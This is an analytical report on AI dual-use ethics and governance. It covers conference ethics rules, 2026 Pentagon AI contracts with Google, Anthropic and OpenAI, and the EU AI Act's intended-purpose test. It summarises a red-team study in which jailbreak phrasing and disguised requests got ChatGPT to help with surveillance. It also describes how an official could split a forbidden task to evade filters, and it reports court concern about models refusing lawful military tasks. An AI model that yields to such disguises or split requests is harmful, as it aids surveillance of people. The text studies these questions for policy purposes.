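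### Joseph Redmon's decision

Joseph Redmon, who created the fast and widely used object detector YOLO ("You Only Look Once") as a graduate student at the University of Washington, later gave up computer-vision research altogether. His 2018 report on YOLO's third version ended with a worry, quoted by Clark (2018) in *NATO designs a cyber defense AI*: "What are we going to do with these detectors now that we have them?" Redmon observed, with heavy sarcasm, that many vision researchers worked at Google and Facebook and that the military funded a lot of the research.

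In February 2020 Redmon said on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer-vision research. *Code No Evil* quotes him as saying that he had loved the work, but that the military applications and privacy concerns "eventually became impossible to ignore". According to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020), he was joining a discussion of a new rule at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, which asked authors to describe the broader impact of their work. Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto argued that predicting such impacts takes expertise and is better left to specialists. Redmon called that "a really bad argument". Others thought he could have done more by staying in the field and using his reputation to raise awareness or moving to medical imaging.

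Joseph Redmon stopped contributing when he quit computer-vision research, but his object detector, YOLO, remained available. His website still lists him as the maintainer of Darknet, the software framework on which he built YOLO. His departure may have prevented very little surveillance if others would have made the same improvements, but it did draw attention to the problem.

Redmon has since returned to computer vision. His talk *The Real AI Alignment Problem*, at a 2026 workshop on AI for peace, drew on the thinking he did after leaving. He now works at the research institute Ai2 on OlmoEarth, a model that interprets satellite images for environmental and humanitarian groups. *OlmoEarth* (2025) says that its developers release the model under a licence that restricts military, defence-related and extractive-industry uses.

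That licence restricts use by purpose, and it gives Ai2 grounds to object if a mining company or an army uses the model. It may not cover everything Redmon worried about. A border police force that used a flood-mapping system for surveillance, the kind of drift *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes, could argue that its work was neither military nor defence-related. And because anyone can download OlmoEarth, its developers would often have no way of knowing about such use.

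Less famous researchers have fewer choices. *Abstracted Away* was written by students who had read the Kalluri study in the first month of their degrees and feared that improving AI would make them complicit. When they raised this with senior colleagues, the advice seemed to assume that the tools were inevitable and that ethics consisted mainly of incremental improvements. This is one group's experience, but it fits the pressure on new researchers to publish on whatever their field rewards.

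### What conferences ask of authors

Conferences are the closest thing the field has to a regulator, because researchers' careers depend on publishing in them. In its 2026 author guidelines, CVPR invites authors to consider whether their work could "directly facilitate injury to living beings" or "develop or extend harmful forms of surveillance". Its examples of such surveillance include predicting people's immigration status from bulk data, and criminal profiling. Authors whose work has significant potential for harm should discuss that harm and suggest ways to reduce it, such as controlling access to the model. Reviewers can refer a paper to an ethics committee, which advises the programme chairs. The chairs expect to reject papers on ethical grounds only in exceptional circumstances. ECCV, the main European vision conference, has almost identical rules for 2026.

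The questions are about what a method could do, so they are broader than a purpose test, but enforcement is weak. CVPR tells its reviewers in separate instructions that it wants to raise awareness without a formal policy "(yet)", although it introduced this check in 2022. Reviewers should give credit for a meaningful discussion of harms, but may not reject a paper just because it has none.

Rules about data are firmer. Authors who use personal data must have clearance from an ethics board or clearly describe the ethical principles they followed. They should not use DukeMTMC-ReID, a re-identification dataset that its creators withdrew. These rules protect the people in the training images but do much less for people who are later tracked with the finished method.

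A paper's stated purpose can easily change while the capability stays the same. When a harmful application is incidental to a paper's main contribution, CVPR's guidelines advise authors to replace it with another, and give the extreme example of replacing ethnicity classification with bird classification. This is worth doing because it avoids publishing a ready-made ethnicity classifier. But a reader could retrain the bird classifier on faces, and a count based on stated tasks would no longer include the paper. CVPR still asks authors who make such a change to mention the potential misuse.

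CVPR also concedes that it is hard to attribute effects to an individual paper, since most papers describe general methods and their impact comes from many papers' combined progress. That is a fair reason not to reject individual object-detection papers, but a poor one for leaving out a discussion of harms, which takes only a paragraph to write.

### When the capability is a general assistant

Someone who wants to build a surveillance system can now ask a chatbot for help instead of reading the research papers. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) tested how much help a member of the public could get from OpenAI's chatbot. They wrote 110 requests in seven categories, including camera networks, profiling individuals and spreading disinformation. Between March and May 2026, they entered each request in a new session on the free website, without logging in.

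Half of the requests were in plain language, and ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of these 55 (60%). When the researchers repeated the other 22 with a standard phrase designed to get round its safeguards, it helped with eight more. The remaining 55 requests were disguised from the start, for example with a fictional story or a claim of official authority, and 40 of these requests succeeded (73%). The disguised requests covered different scenarios from the plain ones, so the gap between 60% and 73% doesn't measure how much the disguises helped.

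ChatGPT helped with 92% of requests that combined several kinds of surveillance and 80% of those about infrastructure, but only 44% of those about disinformation and censorship. Refusing a request didn't always stop it from giving related information. In one case it declined to explain how to suppress dissidents, then described how a surveillance system would identify protest organisers.

These percentages don't estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general, because the researchers developed their requests by trial and error against ChatGPT itself. One person graded the answers, and the website didn't reveal which version of the model was running. Two other AI models agreed with the human grades between 84.5% and 95.5% of the time, which supports the grading but doesn't address the choice of requests. Hussain and Vincent also didn't test whether a web search would have served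 as well. They think the main danger is that ChatGPT gathers scattered information and adapts it to the user's situation, which would help an unskilled person more than an experienced engineer.

ChatGPT has no single intended purpose, but its users often state theirs. One of the plain requests was for instructions on setting up a *covert* audio surveillance network in an apartment, and ChatGPT supplied a design. A purpose test would have caught this, so the failure lies in the safeguards. Another was for a system to recognise faces on 500 cameras at once, which an airport and a secret police force might request in the same words. A test of stated purpose cannot tell those two users apart without more information about them.

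OpenAI can sometimes get that information because it runs the service, whereas researchers who publish a vision paper have no user accounts to monitor or ban. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts it linked to China. It said their users had asked ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human rights demonstrations on social media and passing the results to the Chinese authorities.

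## Pentagon contracts in 2026: stated purposes, named bans and "any lawful use"

A company that runs its own chatbot can see what people type, but it usually can't when the US military uses its model on a classified network, which has no connection to the public internet. In 2026 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each had to decide the terms on which the Pentagon could use their general-purpose models, which can help plan a supply run or an air strike.

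According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered on 9 January that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. Such a term lets the customer use a system for anything the law allows, regardless of the system's intended purpose. Google accepted the term and added a statement of what its system was not intended for. Anthropic insisted on banning two uses by name, and the Pentagon blacklisted it. OpenAI negotiated limits and kept control of the safeguards around its model.

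### Google's statement of intent

Google signed its classified agreement in April 2026, extending one from the previous November. The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, relaying a report by The Information, describes access for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* gives the fullest account of the limits. Google states that the system "is not intended for" mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous weapons, including the choice of their targets, and that the Pentagon should not use it in these ways. A closing phrase makes an exception for use with "appropriate human oversight and control". Google reportedly has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions and has agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

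Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told reporters that the "not intended for" wording has no legal weight. The wording shows that Google would not welcome such a use, but the Pentagon would not breach the contract by going ahead. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center said that "appropriate human oversight" doesn't necessarily require a person to intervene between identifying a target and the order to fire. The oversight condition could also be read as applying to surveillance as well as weapons. On that reading, mass surveillance of Americans would be consistent with Google's stated intentions if it had appropriate human oversight.

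More than 600 Google employees, many of them at its DeepMind laboratory, had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse. The Next Web counted more than 20 directors and vice presidents among the signatories, a third of whom asked to remain anonymous for fear of retaliation. They argued mainly that Google's staff could not find out how the military used a model on a classified network, so the only way to be sure of avoiding serious harm was to turn down all classified work. They were right that only refusal would make Google certain, but a supplier can rarely be certain about any customer. Refusal would also have kept Google's models out of classified translation and logistics, which few of the signatories probably considered inhumane.

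Google replied that it remained committed to the consensus that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. This is a weak defence because the contract does not oblige the Pentagon to follow that consensus. Google could have made a better defence by pointing out that it was selling access to a general model, not developing anything for a particular military task.

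### Selling access and designing weapons

Google had recently pulled out of a more specific project, a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for swarms of autonomous drones. Bloomberg revealed the withdrawal on the day Google confirmed the classified deal. The software would turn a commander's spoken word, such as "left", into instructions for the swarm. According to The Next Web, Google had advanced in the contest before telling the government on 11 February that it was withdrawing. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

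Designing a swarm controller is morally different from selling access to a general model. The designer works on the customer's plan from the start and adapts its product to that plan. On Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, both increase the company's contribution to any wrong the customer commits. The controller also has fewer innocent uses to weigh against the harmful ones than a general model, which thousands of people use to write reports.

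The difference is smaller than it looks, though, for three reasons. First, the general model may contribute more to violence in total. Turning "left" into a flight instruction is a small part of an attack, whereas a model that helps analysts choose among possible targets affects who dies. Classified networks are used for weapons targeting as well as paperwork, so Google can foresee its model being used this way.

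General-purpose models can also now do much of the design work themselves. If the Pentagon's engineers asked Gemini to write the voice-control software that Google had declined to build, Google would have no part in planning the swarm, but its product would do much of the work. A ban on designing weapons made more sense when the supplier's own engineers had to do the designing.

Google's promise to adjust its filters on request may involve it in particular projects. If a filter blocked part of the swarm code and the Pentagon asked Google to loosen it, an engineer who did so would be removing an obstacle to a known weapons project, which is closer to custom work than to selling access.

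We can learn something from the distinction about how closely Google is involved, but little about how much harm Google should expect. The distinction also works badly as a public rule, because neither Google's staff nor its critics can cite the withdrawal as a precedent when the company gave "resourcing" as its reason for leaving.

### Anthropic's two exclusions

US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The California court's order records that the Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while these limits were in force, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

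A ban on named uses avoids the main difficulty with Google's 2018 "principal purpose" clause, which was how to rank a system's various uses. If the Pentagon used Claude for payroll for 99 days and for mass surveillance on the hundredth, it would break the contract. Someone still has to decide what counts as "mass" or "autonomous", but that is a narrower problem.

Anthropic's bans were also narrow. The Decoder reports that Claude supported the Maven system when the military used it to select targets in the war with Iran. Help with targeting is not autonomous warfare if people make the decisions, so a policy with both bans could permit the kind of work that Google's staff protested in 2018.

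The company gave different reasons for the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. That is a judgement about capability, which a better model could make obsolete. The company objected to surveillance because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold phone, travel and purchase records on millions of people. Its analysts could never read them all, which protects most of those people in practice, but a model could do so and write a profile of each person. If every step were lawful, an "any lawful use" term would permit this.

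In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would have no veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, or he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

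Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including any unrelated to defence.

### The two court rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge him in two courts. The 27 August ruling concerned a 2010 procurement law that lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers from sensitive systems. District Judge Rita Lin held that the law is about an adversary secretly sabotaging or subverting a system, not a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond before designating it.

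The evidence of pretext was strong. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the risk assessment after Hegseth had announced its conclusion. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic to say that they were "very close" to a new contract. The government had also stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Neither side disputed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a copy once the Pentagon has deployed it. Lin blocked the designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor.

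On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a case concerning the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, Judge Gregory Katsas noted for the majority that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract barred Claude's use in a continuing operation overseas. In the majority's view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of its opinions on AI policy. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that overconstrained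 models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important military operations to fail.

The September ruling left the August one in place because the courts were applying different laws and the D.C. Circuit doesn't hear appeals from California. One designation is void but the other stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's order still protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its unrelated dealings with defence companies. The government had appealed against an earlier injunction from Lin, and both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

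The courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted, but their accounts of the technology are easier to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic could not switch off a deployed model, and the majority feared that the model could still refuse some tasks because of how Anthropic trained it. It is less clear how serious the danger of refusals was. Lin's order explains that refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention involved the ordinary commercial Claude, not the government version, and describes how the Pentagon tests each model before deploying it. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

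On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, also warns of uncertainty for other contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought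 on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic's victory in August was narrow. Lin protected the company's right to criticise the Pentagon without punishment. Guariglia (2026) points out in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that the ruling did not decide whether a company's choices about how others may use its technology are themselves protected speech. Neither court held that a supplier has a right to sell to the military on restricted terms.

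### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The Next Web groups the deal with Google's and xAI's, which allow any lawful purpose. It also describes Google's two limits, on mass surveillance and on autonomous weapons without human oversight, as echoing red lines that OpenAI had negotiated. So OpenAI seems to have accepted the "any lawful purpose" term while also excluding those two uses.

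OpenAI's agreement differs most clearly from Google's in who controls the safeguards. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in a blog post that it had kept full control of its "safety stack", the filters and other protections around a model. Google will adjust its filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI can apparently refuse. If so, compliance would depend partly on software that blocks forbidden requests, not only on the Pentagon keeping its word.

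In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about these issues. He ran a rival company that had just lost the Pentagon's business, so his assessment isn't neutral. Whether the safeguards work depends on what software can detect on a classified network.

### Who should decide?

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or refuse to fund a war, but the public can't vote out the head of a software company. The D.C. Circuit's view is that balancing the risks of a new technology is up to the President and the Secretary. The argument applies whatever one thinks of Anthropic's two limits. If a vendor with different values forbade the military to use its model in defending a particular ally, many people who support Anthropic would want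 the government to prevail.

Vendors' limits can also cause practical trouble. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its red lines. An officer facing a missile attack shouldn't have to wait for a vendor to answer the phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies, but offering case-by-case exceptions can still turn a contractual ban into a requirement to ask permission. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of something the military depends on.

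Suppliers also have a strong argument that a government contract doesn't remove their share of responsibility for a wrong they make possible. If Amodei believed that Claude would kill the wrong people when left to choose targets, the legality of the use wouldn't have been a good enough reason to sell it for that purpose. The law often permits things that a decent person would refuse to help with. It also changes slowly, and on a classified programme the government's own lawyers may be the only people deciding what it allows.

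This position had support well beyond the technology industry. The D.C. Circuit lists briefs supporting Anthropic, including one from Catholic moral theologians, whose tradition produced the distinction between formal and material cooperation, and another from former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Thayer filed the only outside brief listed for the government.

The two arguments conflict less than they appear to in the lawsuits. Even Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. If Anthropic declines and the Pentagon buys from another company, elected officials still decide how to fight, and nobody has to build what they think is wrong. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

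If only one company had an adequate model, it could block a lawful policy by refusing to sell, and the democratic argument would be very strong. But the Pentagon had other suppliers in 2026, when it signed classified agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Replacing Claude may have been slow and expensive, but Anthropic had no veto over what the military did with other companies' models. It is harder to see why the government also needed to stop defence contractors from buying Claude for unrelated work, and the government conceded in court that no statute authorised that order.

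Selling with conditions is harder to defend than refusing to sell, because the military may depend on a product before it learns how the supplier interprets them. But the Pentagon had accepted these two conditions when it started using Claude. It could reasonably decide not to renew on those terms without treating the supplier as a potential saboteur.

### Enforcement without visibility

Suppose an official on a classified network wants to use location records to list the Americans who attended a series of protests. Government lawyers have decided this is legal, and nobody outside the network knows about it.

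Under Google's wording, the official would be using the system for something it is "not intended for", but Google would have no claim for breach. A cautious Pentagon lawyer could still cite the wording when advising against the project, and it would embarrass the government if the list leaked. It protects Google's reputation more than it protects the protesters, because Google can say afterwards that it never meant the model to be used this way.

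Under Anthropic's policy, the same search would probably be a breach, but Anthropic would be unlikely to find out. Lin's order describes the limits as purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts. The government version of Claude included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. To learn of a breach, the company would have to rely on a whistleblower, a journalist or a contractor's chance remark.

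If Anthropic found out, it could sue or stop supplying new models. Either might matter over time, since Anthropic can't patch a deployed Claude and has to train a complete replacement. But the copy already on the network would keep working, much as a published model would.

A ban that the supplier can't police may still change behaviour, because most officials don't knowingly break contracts and their lawyers have to approve new projects. It also gives a whistleblower a definite rule to point to. The Pentagon was determined to remove the two bans, which suggests it expected them to constrain it, although it may have objected mainly to a vendor setting limits at all.

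Safeguards in the software can work without the supplier monitoring requests. A filter inside the network could refuse to make the list of protesters even if nobody at OpenAI learned of the request. But forbidden requests are probably rare, so even a filter that seldom makes mistakes could block more legitimate requests than forbidden ones. Suppose users send a million requests a day, of which 100 are forbidden. A filter that catches 95% of the forbidden requests and wrongly refuses one in a thousand of the others would stop 95 forbidden requests and about 1,000 legitimate ones. If one of those legitimate requests came from a unit under fire, the D.C. Circuit's worry about overconstrained models would look reasonable.

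A determined official could also split a prohibited task into requests that look harmless. The model might refuse to track protesters but still write code that matches two columns of numbers if nothing shows that they are phone locations. Use in autonomous weapons is even harder to detect. A model that labels the vehicles in an image gets no information about whether an officer will read the label or a program will use it to fire a missile, because human oversight happens after the model has answered. Keeping control of the safety stack therefore gives OpenAI more power over openly stated surveillance requests than over whether a weapon is autonomous.

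An inspector with a security clearance would help most. The monitor in the government version of Claude was already scoring prompts, so an inspector could read the riskiest ones, check what the military did with the answers, and report a breach to the supplier without revealing secrets. The inspector would have to be independent of the unit that wrote the prompts. The Pentagon would also have to agree to terms under which an inspector could find a breach, and Google's terms would not allow that.

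## The EU AI Act's intended-purpose test and general-purpose systems

The "not intended for" wording in Google's contract probably put no obligation on the Pentagon. Under the EU AI Act, however, a supplier's description of what its system is for largely determines the supplier's duties.

### How the Act sorts systems

The Act bans a short list of practices, places detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, and requires some disclosure from others, such as chatbots, which must let people know they are talking to a machine. Other systems have no duties under these categories. In its questions and answers about the Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, puts their share at 85%, an estimate from when it was preparing the proposal.

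The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a product covered by EU safety law, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside body's assessment before sale. The second is when the system's intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and migration, but only the specific uses it names count. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" in the second case. Having a person make the final decision doesn't change the classification, and a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

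An exemption covers systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work, unless they profile people. Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must set up risk management, check its data, arrange logging and human oversight, complete a conformity assessment and register the system in an EU database.

Intended purpose matters less for safety components. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, software counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if it is intended only for convenience or efficiency. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives lift doors as an example. A manufacturer can't avoid the rules by calling its door software a comfort feature, because the doors could still crush someone. The Act has no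 comparable test for a hiring tool, which is high-risk only if hiring is among its intended purposes.

### An idea from product safety

Boine and Rolnick trace the concept of intended purpose to product-safety law, where it works well. If a company makes software that looks for tumours in breast scans, it can use that purpose to decide which patients and scanners to test the software on, and the regulator can use it to decide which errors count as dangerous. A hospital that used the software on lungs would know that nobody had tested it for that.

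A chatbot's purpose is much less useful to a tester. The same assistant can write a wedding speech, mark an exam and summarise a medical record, and an error rate that is harmless in one of these tasks may be unacceptable in another. "Helping with text" describes its purpose accurately, but a tester can't work out from that description which errors matter.

Boine and Rolnick think the drafters had software with a narrower purpose in mind than general-purpose systems. One of the best-known AI scandals of the 2010s concerned COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. A probation officer enters details such as a defendant's age and number of previous arrests, and the program returns a score. The purpose of such a program is easy to state in one line and put on a list. The Commission's 2020 white paper proposed judging risk by sector and intended use, and the 2021 proposal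 kept that approach although GPT-3 had come out in between. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose AI only after the release of ChatGPT, and Boine and Rolnick compare adding them to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

They were writing about the European Parliament's draft of June 2023, so some of their objections may not apply to the final Act. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose *models*, which it sorts by capability. But a finished product such as a chatbot is a *system*, and their criticism holds there because the high-risk rules still sort systems mostly by purpose.

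### Letting providers write their own purpose

High-risk duties are expensive, and providers write the documents that show their systems' intended purpose. Providers therefore have an incentive to advertise an assistant for every kind of office work and exclude the high-risk kinds in terms of service that few customers read.

The Commission tries to prevent this in its draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026. Paragraph 12 concerns systems that the provider's materials present as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions". If those materials don't consistently limit the system's application or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat the intended purpose as including such uses, particularly those that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product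 positioning promote the excluded use.

Under this reading, a provider can't benefit from saying nothing. If it sells an all-purpose assistant and never mentions recruitment, recruitment is probably one of the assistant's intended purposes. If it consistently rules recruitment out, an employer who uses the assistant to choose staff is misusing it. The provider still decides whether to rule out recruitment, but it can't do so and also advertise to recruiters.

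BSA, a software industry group, objects in *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that this turns the purpose test into "a capability test", and argues that no provider can technically prevent every foreseeable high-risk use of a general-purpose system. That seems to misread the draft, which asks providers to describe their limits clearly in all their materials and doesn't require them to make other uses impossible. An assistant that is able to rank CVs can therefore stay outside the high-risk category. BSA has a better case against the phrase "feasible and reasonably foreseeable", which does make capability relevant when the provider's documents don't settle whether a use is intended. But the Commission needs some way to interpret vague documents, and what the product can do is a sensible place to start.

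A more serious weakness is that paragraph 12 may be too easy to satisfy. Annex III is a finite list, so a provider could copy it into every brochure and manual under the heading "prohibited uses". The paragraph covers how the provider presents its system, but doesn't require the provider to find out whether customers respect the limits, or to reconsider the system's purpose if most of them don't.

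The guidelines won't be binding even once final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission closed its consultation on 23 July (Borak, 2026, *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns*). BSA was still asking for changes to the draft in September.

Critics outside industry want the final guidance to be stricter. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, the digital rights group CDT Europe thinks some of the draft's examples wrongly suggest that human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk category. The group points out that people tend to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendation even when the decision is formally theirs.

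### An employer screens job applicants

Suppose a company sells a general assistant by subscription. Its terms, website and manual all forbid customers from using it to screen job applicants. A retailer gets 400 applications for a job, uploads them, asks the assistant to score each applicant out of ten, and interviews the top 20.

Scoring applicants is a high-risk use. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page lists "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example, and ADVANT Nctm reports that the draft guidelines include tools that rank or score candidates. The use would still be high-risk if a manager read every score before choosing whom to interview. The retailer also couldn't easily rely on the exemption for narrow tasks, because scoring people on their suitability for a job looks like profiling. It would have had a much better case for the exemption if it had asked the assistant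 only to put the CVs into a common format.

The assistant was not high-risk when the company sold it, since the company had excluded this use everywhere. Under Article 25(1) of the Act, anyone who modifies the intended purpose of such a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The article expressly includes general-purpose systems. The retailer therefore changes from a deployer to a provider and has to do the risk management, conformity assessment and registration itself, even if it has not changed the software.

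That result depends on the retailer having "modified" the assistant's purpose. Building a screening tool on top of the assistant and giving it to every branch manager would surely count. It is less clear whether a recruiter who pastes some CVs into a chat window has modified the purpose or just ignored the instructions. If pasting in CVs doesn't count, there may be no provider with high-risk duties, and applicants would lose the protection those duties were meant to give them. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, with more detail on when it applies.

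Article 25(2) deals with the original seller. When someone else becomes the provider, the seller stops being the provider of that specific system but normally has to help its successor. The Digital Omnibus spells out what this help includes:

- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing

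The same amendment exempts a seller from these duties if it has clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk one. The seller in the example has done so, and therefore doesn't have to help the retailer under this paragraph. The retailer then has to show that the assistant treats applicants fairly without having seen the data behind it. The retailer might still get some information, because providers of general-purpose models must give documentation to companies that build systems on them. Article 25(4) also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but a seller that has forbidden the use has little reason to sign one.

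A retailer that takes the law seriously would stop using a general-purpose assistant to score job applicants, or buy a tool designed for recruitment. This would be good for applicants, but it depends on the retailer knowing the rule or an authority finding out about the scoring. Applicants who never hear back are unlikely to learn that an assistant gave them a low score.

The outcome changes if the seller describes the same assistant differently. The table assumes that the Commission adopts paragraph 12 as drafted.

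| Seller's materials | Assistant when sold | Who has the provider's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude screening throughout | Not high-risk | The retailer, if it has modified the purpose |
| Offer help with "any task" and exclude nothing | High-risk | The seller |
| Exclude screening in the terms, but show a happy recruiter in the adverts | High-risk | The seller |

The applicants face the same risk of an unfair score in every row, but the party that has to reduce that risk changes. The seller is usually better able to reduce it because it can test and correct the model.

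A company might also try to avoid the high-risk rules by dividing the work, with one AI agent extracting each applicant's experience, another comparing it with the job description, and a third sorting the results. The draft guidelines would treat the three as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. BSA complains that the maker of a harmless component could face high-risk duties because of what somebody else built with it. The final guidelines could address this by specifying that the company that combines the components is the provider.

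None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason was late technical standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first high-risk standards only in October 2026. Until December 2027, the retailer can screen applicants with the assistant without breaking these parts of the Act, though it may still break the seller's terms or discrimination and data protection laws.

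### Where foreseeable misuse comes in

The Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse matters most in Article 9, on risk management. The provider of a high-risk system has to evaluate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. For example, the maker of a recruitment tool should consider whether customers will use it to decide whom to dismiss.

But Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems, and a system is usually high-risk because of its intended purpose. The seller of the general assistant can easily foresee that employers will screen applicants with it. By excluding that use, the seller makes the screening a misuse and also avoids the article that would have required it to plan for misuse. The provider's duty to consider misuse therefore depends on whether it admits to a risky purpose, which is very close to what the objection to purpose-based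 rules predicts.

The Act also takes misuse into account in its rules on general-purpose models, which have applied since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have two more years to comply. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content, though open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. If a model has "systemic risk", its provider must also assess and reduce the large-scale dangers it poses. A recital to the Act lists misuse among the factors that influence those dangers.

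The Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes this if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. A provider can contest the presumption with evidence that its model is less capable than the amount of training suggests. The Commission says safety measures generally don't count as such evidence, because they reduce the risk without changing what kind of model it is.

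Under the Act, disclaimers on systems count for more than safeguards on models. Paragraph 12 lets a seller keep its assistant out of the high-risk category with consistent disclaimers, even if customers ignore them, but the developer of the underlying model can't get out of the systemic-risk category even with filters that work.

The rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems also differ on when a customer becomes a provider. As a rule of thumb, the Commission regards a company that modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. A retailer that fine-tuned the model on its past hiring decisions would use a tiny fraction of that, so it wouldn't become the model's provider. But it could still become the provider of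 a high-risk system just by deciding to use the model for hiring.

The capability rules cover some dangers that a purpose test would miss. Nobody sells a chatbot for breaking into hospital computers, but the developer of a very capable model has to consider that somebody will try to use it that way. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how they have changed their safety practices in response. It also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. The purpose test has a similar problem. An inspector could check a figure for computing power against hardware records, but has no equivalent way to check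 an intention.

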